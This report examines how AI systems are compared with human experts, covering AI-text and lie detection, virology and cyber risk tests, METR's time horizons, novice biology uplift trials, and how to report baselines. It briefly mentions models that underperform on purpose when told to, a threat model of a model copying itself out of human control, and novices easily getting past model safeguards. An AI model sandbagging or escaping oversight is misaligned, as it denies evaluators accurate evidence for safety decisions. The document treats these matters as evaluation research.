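Russell and colleagues then made the machine-written articles harder to detect. They used other models, paraphrased some articles and finally asked OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid the clues that the five experts said they looked for. This last "humanised" set was therefore designed to fool those five experts. The table covers all 300 articles, half of them written by people.

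| Judge | AI articles caught | Humanised AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Average of the five experts | 86.9% | 74.0% | 5.6% |
| Pangram, standard setting | 98.0% | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| Pangram, setting for humanised text | 99.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Binoculars, more sensitive setting | 66.7% | 6.7% | 1.3% |

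Pangram, a commercial detector, beat every individual expert but roughly tied with their vote. The vote made one error in 300 and Pangram made five or six, depending on the setting. Binoculars, an open-source detector, missed nearly all the humanised articles. These results could support a claim that AI beats experts, matches them or loses badly, depending on the detector and on whether the experts are judged individually or by their vote.

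The vote also hides a large failure by one expert, who caught none of the 30 humanised articles because o1-pro's contractions and slang seemed human. Another expert wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles in the same batch. Reading an article cost $2 per expert, or $10 for a vote. That might be reasonable before accusing a student of cheating, but not for checking every post on a forum.

False alarms matter most when nearly all the writing is human. If 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and a detector performs as Pangram's standard setting did here, it will catch 49 of them and wrongly flag 19 of the other 950, so humans will have written more than a quarter of the flagged essays. The experts' vote had no false alarms in 150 human articles, but its true rate could still be up to about 2%.

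The rates for students could also be quite different. All the human articles came from major American publications, with professional editors and consistent style. The test included no essays by inexperienced writers or people writing in a second language, so it did not measure how fairly the experts or the detectors judge such writing.

### Lies and the habit of belief

People tend to believe what others tell them, which psychologists call truth bias. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises Bond and DePaulo's review of more than 200 studies, in which people without special training judged 54% of statements correctly. They were right about 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

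Some language models have the opposite tendency. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash took on various personas and judged whether human speakers in recordings were lying. In one study, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the true statements (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*).

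The share of lies in the test would determine whether the AI or the human judges scored higher. The table applies those accuracy rates to different mixes of lies and truths, assuming that neither the AI nor the humans change how they judge.

| Share of statements that are lies | People's accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 26% |
| 50% | 54% | 53% |
| 90% | 48% | 79% |

The AI and the human judges are equally accurate when about 52% of the statements are lies. On the standard bell-curve model, both have an AUC of about 0.56, so they are equally bad at telling lies from truths. The difference is that the AI is much more likely to call a statement a lie. The human rates come from other experiments with other statements, so this calculation shows how much the mix of lies and truths can affect the comparison, but not how people would have done on the same recordings.

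Markowitz and Levine also report that, in interviews where people had exceeded 70% accuracy in earlier research, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of lies reflected real conditions. A model that labels nearly everyone a liar would score this low if most speakers were honest. The earlier research also shows that 54% is not a fixed limit on human accuracy, since people do much better in some kinds of interview.

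However, when speakers described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of them truthful and reached 57.7% accuracy, its best result. The model dates from 2024, and other models have been much more likely to judge statements true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people judged 59% to 64% of statements true, while language models judged 67% to 99% true.

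Newer models and more elaborate prompts have not removed these biases. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did well on true statements but poorly on lies. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), small models called more statements deceptive when asked to reason step by step, while larger models still tended to judge statements truthful.

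*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) shows how easily a prompt can change a model's threshold for judging a statement true without making the model much more accurate. The researchers gave language models different theories of lying to consult. With truth-default theory, which holds that people normally presume honesty, the models judged 88.1% of statements true. With the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, they judged only 32.2% true. Average accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8% across the theories and was 54.6% overall, almost exactly the human average in Bond and DePaulo's review.

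A researcher could therefore make the same model seem better or worse than people by changing the theory in the prompt or the share of lies in the test. Software built to detect lies may have a more genuine advantage. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues report that an algorithm trained on labelled examples detected lies in written statements more accurately than people did.

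## Which humans are frontier models compared with in capability and risk evaluations?

AI companies and government bodies test whether new models could help someone develop a weapon, break into computer networks or speed up AI research. They often compare a model's score with that of human experts, and treat a match as a sign that the model may need stronger safeguards. A model would reach that point sooner against a weaker group of experts than against a stronger one.

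Some risk decisions use other human comparisons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation in 2025, partly because novices did notably better with AI help in the company's own trials on acquiring biological weapons. The nonprofit METR compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the time people take to finish software tasks, and judged that the model added little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself out of human control. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

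### Virologists working alone

Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. The virologists who supplied the human baseline had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report that these virologists scored 22.2% on average and that the leading model in the original study outscored 94% of them, even in their own specialities.

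Testing virologists in their own fields makes them a stronger baseline than the generalists in Microsoft's study, who faced cases from all of medicine. They are still a weaker baseline than a working laboratory, where people consult each other and can spend days on a problem. The choice of threshold also matters, because a model could outperform nine out of ten virologists, putting it well above average, and still miss a threshold set at the 94th percentile.

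The experts' low score partly reflects the marking, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a virologist judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

$$0.78^6 \approx 23\%.$$

A model that was 90% accurate on each statement would score 53%. A model can therefore more than double the experts' score by being 12 percentage points more accurate on each statement.

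Developers do not always use the whole test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that need images and cautions that its results apply only to the remaining 107. Comparing a score on those 107 with the experts' average on all 279 could mislead. If experts scored 30% on the text questions and 17% on the image questions, their overall score would be about 22%. A text-only model that scored 25% would then seem to beat the experts, even though they scored five points higher on the questions it answered.

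### PhDs, policy specialists and estimates

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with people who have a PhD in biology or chemistry, or equivalent experience such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives one score for each group of experts but not the number of people or the spread of their scores, so readers cannot tell whether a model that beats the group's score also beats its best members. The baseline could be weak for laboratory troubleshooting if many of the experts came from policy, because a policy specialist may know little about why an experiment failed.

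AISI expresses AI leads as a percentage of the experts' score, which makes them sound larger than they would in percentage points. The last two columns of the table convert its figures.

| Test | Experts' score | AI lead relative to experts | AI's approximate score | AI lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 60% | 61% | 23 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% | 83% | 39 |

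These leads are large on either scale. However, other language models mark the troubleshooting answers, and AISI says that checking the quality of such markers remains a major part of its work. If the markers favour the way language models write, the true leads are smaller.

For computer security, AISI rates tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In 2025 it tested the first model to complete any task at its "expert" level, which typically requires more than ten years of experience. Completing one such task is much weaker evidence of expert ability than matching an expert across many. AISI also defines its apprentice level inconsistently, as less than one year of experience in its summary but one to three years in its glossary. It charts the length of cyber tasks that models can complete using experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. If those estimates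 are too high, the models look more capable than they are.

### Timing people on software tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time people need. METR pays people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and works out a typical time $t$ for each task. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that can be written as

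$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If people had taken twice as long on every task, $h$ would double even though the model solved the same tasks. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

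METR estimates how long a task typically takes people by averaging only the successful attempts. If five people try a task, and two finish in two and four hours while the other three give up after eight, METR's estimate is the geometric mean of the two successes, about 2.8 hours. Leaving out failures therefore tends to make people look faster and the AI less capable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. In a note for METR on the method's limitations (2026), one of the method's main authors defends leaving them out on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

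The human participants' unfamiliarity with the work has the opposite effect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience who start each task with little background. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their normal job. If someone who knew the code were three times as fast, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to four hours of that person's work. Including the failed attempts would raise this to between five and six hours, so the two corrections would only partly cancel out.

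Models can look much less impressive when compared with experienced staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Unfamiliarity is only one possible reason for the difference, since METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most work and answers that a computer can check.

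Human reliability matters as well as speed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model succeeds more often than METR's human testers. If people finish 40% of eight-hour tasks and a model finishes 45%, the model outperforms people at that length even though its 50% horizon is shorter than eight hours. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period. But it treats every human failure as a lack of ability, so it overstates the AI's relative performance if people often failed for other reasons.

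### A work week of software tasks

METR's figures have risen quickly, and so has their uncertainty. The set of tasks also changed over the period the table covers.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 1 hour 50 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
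| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | – |

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set had few very long tasks and that METR had more often guessed how long those tasks take humans. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

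METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. In the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal gives the original pace as about four months, but Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

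The absolute length of a time horizon matters when someone uses it as a danger threshold. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports METR's suggestion that a model might need a horizon of tens of hours to automate much of AI research, and one month to do catastrophic harm to society. The latest models seem to have reached the first threshold. ErnestScribbler calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 40 hours, about one work week, could then really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92, which is a serious problem for anyone judging a single model.

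The same error matters much less for forecasting. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, in about seven months. Changing the starting point by a factor of 2.3 moves that date by only about four months. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But it was impossible to test whether METR used more skilled people for harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

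A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and equal proportional increases in it may not reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

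Task length also doesn't measure which abilities a task needs. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so a 40-hour horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that a model could replace a researcher. The model could still speed researchers up a great deal. Another METR study from the same month, cited by Newsroom America, found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

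### False alarms and false reassurance

A weak human baseline makes a model look dangerous too early. A developer might then block legitimate biology questions or delay a useful product because the model beat people who knew little about the subject. After repeated false alarms, decision-makers may also start to ignore warnings.

An unusually strong human baseline can give false reassurance about a model's risks. Someone planning harm could benefit from the advice of an ordinary virologist, so a model can be dangerous long before it beats the best virologists. Removing the questions that models answer well also gives false reassurance. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and experts get 50. The developer then removes 40 questions as too easy. The model had answered all 40 correctly, and the experts had answered 25 correctly. On the remaining 60, the experts outscore the model by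 42% to 33%.

METR says it mostly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. A low score on such tasks therefore partly reflects how METR chose them, and does not show that a model is safe.

Testers can also fail to get a model's best work. When AISI improved one model's instructions and tools, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A person who wants to misuse a model may put more effort into its instructions than the testers did. Models can also deliberately underperform when told to, although AISI found no sign of them reasoning about doing so unprompted in more than 2,700 records of past tests.

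How cautious a developer should be depends on the cost of each error. If $p$ is the probability that a model is dangerous, $C_m$ the cost of missing the danger and $C_a$ the cost of unnecessary safeguards, adding the safeguards is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_m}.$$

If missing the danger would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards once the probability of danger exceeds about 5%. This threshold assumes that the safeguards work fully, and it is higher if they only partly reduce the danger.

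Because errors have different consequences in each case, a safety decision needs a different standard of proof from an advertisement. A hypothetical model that answers 21 of the VCT's 107 text questions correctly scores 19.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 28%. If experts average 22% on the same questions, the result doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than they are. A company advertising its model as better than experts should have to show that the low end of the interval is above the human baseline, while one claiming that its model is safe should have to show that the high end is below it.

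The right people to compare a model with also depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A company selling an AI to laboratories should compare it with the scientists it would assist or replace, working with their usual tools and colleagues. A safety decision should rest on a comparison with the least skilled expert whose help would make a dangerous project noticeably easier. A model that falls short of that expert might still help a competent team by saving it time, so a question-answering test alone cannot rule out danger.

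### Can novices use what the model knows?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI could raise novices to expert level on biology questions. Ten people with little or no biology experience answered the question-based tests, alternating between tasks with AI help and tasks with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while virologists scored 22.2%.

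The evidence that AI helped is much stronger than the evidence that the novices overtook the experts. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the virologists. Two people attempted each of 60 questions. If about half of the 120 attempts had AI help, the 95% confidence interval for the AI-assisted novices' score would run from roughly 18% to 40%, which includes the experts' score. Novices with AI also beat experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but scored lower than they did on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%).

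Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without. That figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times, which is still a large effect.

The novices often did worse with AI than the AI did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice the score of novices who had access to several models. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a novice would do with its help, as AMIE's score did for the clinicians who used it. The gap could shrink as people learn to use AI better. Safeguards did little to limit the help novices got, since 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

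AISI found a similar benefit in planning. Non-experts who used AI to write instructions for a virology experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this odds ratio would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that gave a different result. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that model a virology workflow. They received no guidance on methods, and the AI models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

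Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. For the difference to be statistically significant, about 13 people in the AI group would have had to succeed, a rate more than two and a half times that of the other group.

Other measures suggest AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

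The participants' records help explain why the models' strong test scores did not lead to more completed work. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got technical details wrong on a harder task. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because they struggled with physical techniques that are easier to watch than to read about.

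AISI is more positive about practical help. It reports that novices using AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding could be because more motivated people both used AI more and worked harder. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier AI use and success at growing cells.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers and governments should either show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or put much stronger safeguards in place before wide release. The laboratory trial does not meet that standard, because its results are consistent with AI more than doubling novices' success. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer of the technical errors that held participants back. Neither study tested people with laboratory training,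 who would be better at the physical work and quicker to notice when a model was wrong.

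## How should a human baseline be designed and reported?

Published human baselines rarely include enough detail for readers to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI systems that handle images and text. Only 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for its human judges. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point to a well-known claim that a classifier had surpassed people at recognising images, which relied on a human baseline of one person.

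### From the claim to the data

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether an AI finds pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the general radiologists who read them overnight. That question defines the target population, meaning the items, the people and the working conditions. The group still has to choose a measure, such as sensitivity at the radiologists' specificity, and decide how large a lead must be to matter.

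Researchers should write all this down before anyone runs the AI, so that nobody can adjust the claim to fit the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of evaluation bodies from nine countries and the EU, endorses this kind of preregistration in its July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*.

The items should come from a defined source, such as every overnight chest X-ray from the group's hospitals in one year. If positives are rare, the researchers can include more of them, as long as they record each item's chance of selection. Say the year produced 10,000 X-rays and later tests confirmed pneumonia in 300. The researchers take all 300 and a random 700 of the other 9,700. Each negative in the test represents about 14 in the hospitals, so the researchers can restore the real proportions when they analyze the results. They couldn't do this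 with hand-picked cases, because nobody would know how many others each one represented.

Excluding items can bias a good sample. The researchers should set the exclusion rules before they see any answers from the AI or the human judges, and record how many items each rule removes. An X-ray that the AI cannot process should stay in the test and count as a failure for the AI. If the hospitals would send such X-rays to a radiologist, the researchers can instead test that arrangement, using the radiologist's answer in place of the AI's.

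Cowley and colleagues suggest screening out items that people may find too difficult or frustrating, because discouraged participants stop trying. That would change the mix of items, possibly in favour of either the humans or the AI. Shorter sessions would deal with discouragement without changing the mix. Removing careless participants also needs caution, because it usually raises the human score. Researchers should choose the test for carelessness in advance and report the human score with and without the people who failed it.

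The raters should come from the group named in the claim, which here means radiologists who work overnight. Volunteers may be keener or more confident than their colleagues, so it is best to invite people at random from the staff list and report how many declined. Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team as raters, because their ideas about how to do the task could skew their results.

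People and the AI system should have the same information, tools and time, unless the researchers can justify a difference. This can take careful design, as in Cowley and colleagues' own experiment, which compared how well people and an algorithm learn a new category from a single example. Participants studied five classes of objects, with five examples of each, then saw one example of a sixth class and sorted six new objects. The researchers used computer-generated nonsense objects so that people could not draw on everyday experience. They also showed blurred reminders of the earlier images, because the algorithm could store every image perfectly and people could not.

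Those choices suit a claim about the ability to learn, but they would be wrong for the hospital group, whose radiologists should have the screens, patient notes and earlier scans they use at work. Researchers who want to support both kinds of claim can report human results under two conditions, as Microsoft did for physicians with and without references.

Each side also needs practice material that does not appear in the final test. For the AI, the International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a small test, this leaves few questions for the final score, about 25 out of 100. A judge who answered 20 of those 25 correctly would score 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 91%. The human baseline has to cover the same 25 questions, because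 the tuning questions may be easier or harder.

Finally, the researchers should publish the results item by item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that total scores cannot show whether a test contains faulty questions or whether its answers have leaked into training data. They have started a public repository, OpenEval, for item-level results from AI models. They also take a warning sign from educational testing. If generally strong performers do worse on an item than weak ones, this suggests that the official answer is wrong.

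A study that compares AI with human judges needs to publish a table with one row per answer, listing the item's type, its chance of selection, a code for the judge, the answer and the time taken. Anyone could then recalculate the AI's lead for a different mix of items, drop a suspect item, or work out how well the judges would have done by voting.

### Uncertainty over items and people

Another set of X-rays would have given a somewhat different result, and so would another group of radiologists. A confidence interval that accounts for only one of these sources of variation is too narrow for a claim about radiologists in general.

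Radiology researchers deal with this through multi-reader multi-case analysis, which treats both the readers and the cases as samples. In the simplest design, each of $R$ raters judges each of $I$ items. The variance of the AI's measured lead is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{lead}) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{IR}.$$

$\sigma_I$ measures how much the lead varies from item to item, $\sigma_R$ measures how much raters differ in skill, and $\sigma_E$ measures the remaining variation, such as a good radiologist's occasional slip on an easy case. Adding items does not reduce the $\sigma_R$ term, and adding raters does not reduce the $\sigma_I$ term.

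The table shows the 95% margin of error for four designs, using made-up but plausible values of $\sigma_I = 0.30$, $\sigma_R = 0.08$ and $\sigma_E = 0.35$.

| Design | Total readings | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 radiologists each read the same 100 X-rays | 500 | ±9.7 |
| 5 radiologists each read the same 400 X-rays | 2,000 | ±7.8 |
| 20 radiologists each read the same 100 X-rays | 2,000 | ±7.0 |
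| 25 radiologists each read a different 20 X-rays | 500 | ±5.1 |

A researcher who treated the 500 readings in the first row as independent would calculate a margin of error of only ±4.1 points. A six-point AI lead would then exceed the margin of error, although the correct margin is well over twice as wide. Even ±9.7 is slightly too narrow, because five people give only a rough estimate of how much radiologists differ.

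Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by simulation, with a bootstrap that resamples both items and people. For the first design in the table, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 X-rays at random from the 100 in the test, returning each one before the next draw. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw five radiologists from the five in the same way.
3. Score the AI and the drawn radiologists on the drawn X-rays, and record the AI's lead.
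4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded leads forms the confidence interval.

Each draw must keep the AI's and the radiologists' answers to an X-ray together, because the same X-rays are often hard for both. If some patients have several X-rays, the researchers should draw patients instead. If they deliberately included extra positives, they should draw positives and negatives separately.

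The method fails with very few people. With two radiologists, half of the draws would contain the same person twice, and resampling cannot show how a third would have done.

Whether both terms belong in the calculation depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the AI beat these five radiologists, their differences from other radiologists don't matter. In a 2026 report, AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. NIST recommends a type of regression called a generalised linear mixed model, which it tried on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

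This kind of regression can estimate each item's difficulty and each judge's ability together. When raters see different items, as in the last row of the table, it can therefore adjust for some raters having got harder X-rays. NIST compared AI models with one another, so a comparison with people would need an extra term for differences between raters.

### Reweighting to the mix found in practice

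Suppose people score 95% on easy items and 70% on hard ones, while an AI scores 93% and 80%. The researchers test 500 items of each kind.

| Share of hard items | People | AI | Lead | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 82.5% | 86.5% | AI by 4.0 | ±3.0 |
| 10%, as in practice | 92.5% | 91.7% | People by 0.8 | ±2.7 |

The AI and the human raters tie when one item in six is hard. The margins of error assume that one rater judges each item, raters' errors are unrelated to the AI's, and all raters are equally skilled.

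The same 1,000 items therefore give clear evidence of an AI lead on the test, but no clear evidence of a lead either way in practice. People could be anywhere from 3.5 points ahead to 1.9 points behind there. To shrink the margin of error to 0.8 points, the researchers would need about 5,700 items of each kind. The original test better supports the conclusion that neither side is ahead by much on the ordinary mix and that the AI is better on hard items.

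Cowley and colleagues measured scores close to these. On the five classes that participants and the algorithm had studied, people scored 94.6% on easy trials and 71.9% on hard ones, while the algorithm scored 92.7% and 79.6%. The algorithm leads 86.2% to 83.3% when half the trials are hard, but people lead 92.3% to 91.4% when 10% are hard.

Reweighting the other five classes could not have revealed the algorithm's weakness on the sixth if the researchers had left that class out of their experiment. Both sides had seen only one example of it. The algorithm fell to 54.4% on easy trials and 36.7% on hard ones, while people did about as well as before. If a sixth of the objects come from that class, people lead by about 83% to 79% even when half the trials are hard.

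When a type of item is missing, researchers can at least calculate how much it might matter. If the measured lead is $L$ and the missing items make up a share $m$ of those found in practice, then

$$(1-m)L - m \;\le\; \text{lead in practice} \;\le\; (1-m)L + m.$$

If an AI leads people by four points on a test set that is missing 10% of the original items, its lead across all items could be anywhere from −6.4 to 13.6 points. The lower limit assumes that the AI gets every missing item wrong and people get them all right, and the upper limit assumes the reverse. Most real cases will fall well inside these limits, but a developer who wants to claim a narrower range should test some of the missing items.

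Reweighting also assumes that people judge each type of item the same way in any mix, an assumption that failed badly in the Swedish mammogram study. The only remedy is to collect human judgements at close to the real prevalence, or to use decisions people have already made at work.

### What existing guidance asks for

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people to develop *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Under the guideline, researchers should list their exclusions in order and say whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. They should also report the range of severity among those with the disease, and whether the mix of cases matches the population in which clinicians would use the AI.

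These are the right questions about items, but STARD-AI has no line for a human comparison group. A study could complete the whole checklist without reporting how many radiologists the AI had outperformed. Someone also has to enforce the checklist. One filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has blanks beside intended sample size, fairness assessments and data availability.

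Cowley and colleagues give much better guidance on the human participants. They ask researchers to consider how human and machine abilities differ, to test both on matching items, and to follow good practice from psychology, such as running a pilot and reporting how much participants vary. They say less about whether the items resemble those found in practice. Their advice to include a wide range of difficulty could easily produce a test in which half the items are hard.

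Government guidance on language models focuses on automated tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. In August, NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

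The International Network, building on AI 800-2, says that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust", but not how many people that takes or how to choose them. It also leaves out expert assessments, studies of how much AI helps people, and the interpretation of results. Most claims that AI outperforms humans arise in these areas.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with the AI Act. It requires evaluations to have three qualities:

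- Internal validity means that the results are accurate for the test itself, which a developer might show with a large enough sample and proof that the model had not trained on the test.
- External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, which a developer might show by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

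The Code's appendix on evaluations does not mention human baselines. It suggests qualifications for the people who run the tests, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, but none for the people whose scores serve as a comparison. Still, a developer that cites experts' scores as evidence of safety would struggle to show external validity without saying who the experts were.

The most detailed requirements for human baselines are in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. They also ask for the participants' scores with a measure of uncertainty, their time limit, tools and incentives, and any differences from the AI's test. But STREAM's checklist has no line for which test items developers removed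 or why.

| Guidance | Do test items resemble real ones? | Which items did researchers exclude? | Who were the human judges? | What time and tools did they have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Asks | Asks | – | – |
| Cowley and colleagues | Asks for varied difficulty | – | Asks | Asks |
| International Network | Asks in general terms | – | Asks only for robust baselines | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Asks in general terms | – | – | – |
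| STREAM | Asks which threat the test relates to | – | Asks | Asks |

Together, STARD-AI and STREAM would cover most of what a reader needs, but not the AI's lead over human judges on the mix of items found in practice, or a confidence interval that accounts for variation in both items and people.

### A reporting table

The table below combines the two halves and adds the missing lines. If the lines on source, mix or exclusions are empty, the result applies only to the items in the test. If the lines on people or conditions are empty, it applies only to the people who took part.

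| Line | What to report | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Items, people, conditions and measure, with the date of registration | The claim came after the results |
| Source | Where and when the items arose, and how researchers drew them | Researchers picked items by hand |
| Mix | Shares of positive and hard items, in the test and in practice | Only the test's shares appear |
| Exclusions | Each rule in order, with the number of items it removed | A rule depends on either side's answers |
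| Reference standard | Who or what supplied the answers, and how many are in dispute | The human judges supplied them |
| People | Number, training, recruitment, refusals and removals | "Experts" with no stated field |
| Conditions | Information, tools, time and pay, and how the AI's conditions differed | Differences without a reason |
| AI | Version, instructions, tuning items and number of runs | Tuning on the test items |
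| Scoring | Operating point, and treatment of missing or inconclusive answers | A threshold chosen after the results |
| Result | Sensitivity and specificity for both sides, and the spread among people | Only an average or a ratio |
| Uncertainty | An interval that covers both items and people | Readings treated as independent |
| Lead in practice | The lead reweighted to the real mix, and any missing types of item | Only the lead on the test |
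| Data | One row per answer, or the name of a body that holds the rows | Only totals |

A risk evaluation needs extra lines because someone will use it to decide whether a model is safe to release. Most of these lines adapt STREAM's requirements.

| Extra line for risk | What to report | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The harm in question, and the level of human skill that would matter for it | A comparison with the world's best experts only |
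| Decision rule | The result that would have changed the decision, fixed in advance | No result could have changed it |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and how hard testers tried to get round them | Refusals counted as inability |
| Effort | The tools, instructions and time used to get the model's best work | Less effort than a determined attacker would make |
| No human baseline | The reason, and the comparison that replaces it | A comparison with the previous model only |
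| Withheld details | The independent body that has checked them | Nobody outside the company has seen them |
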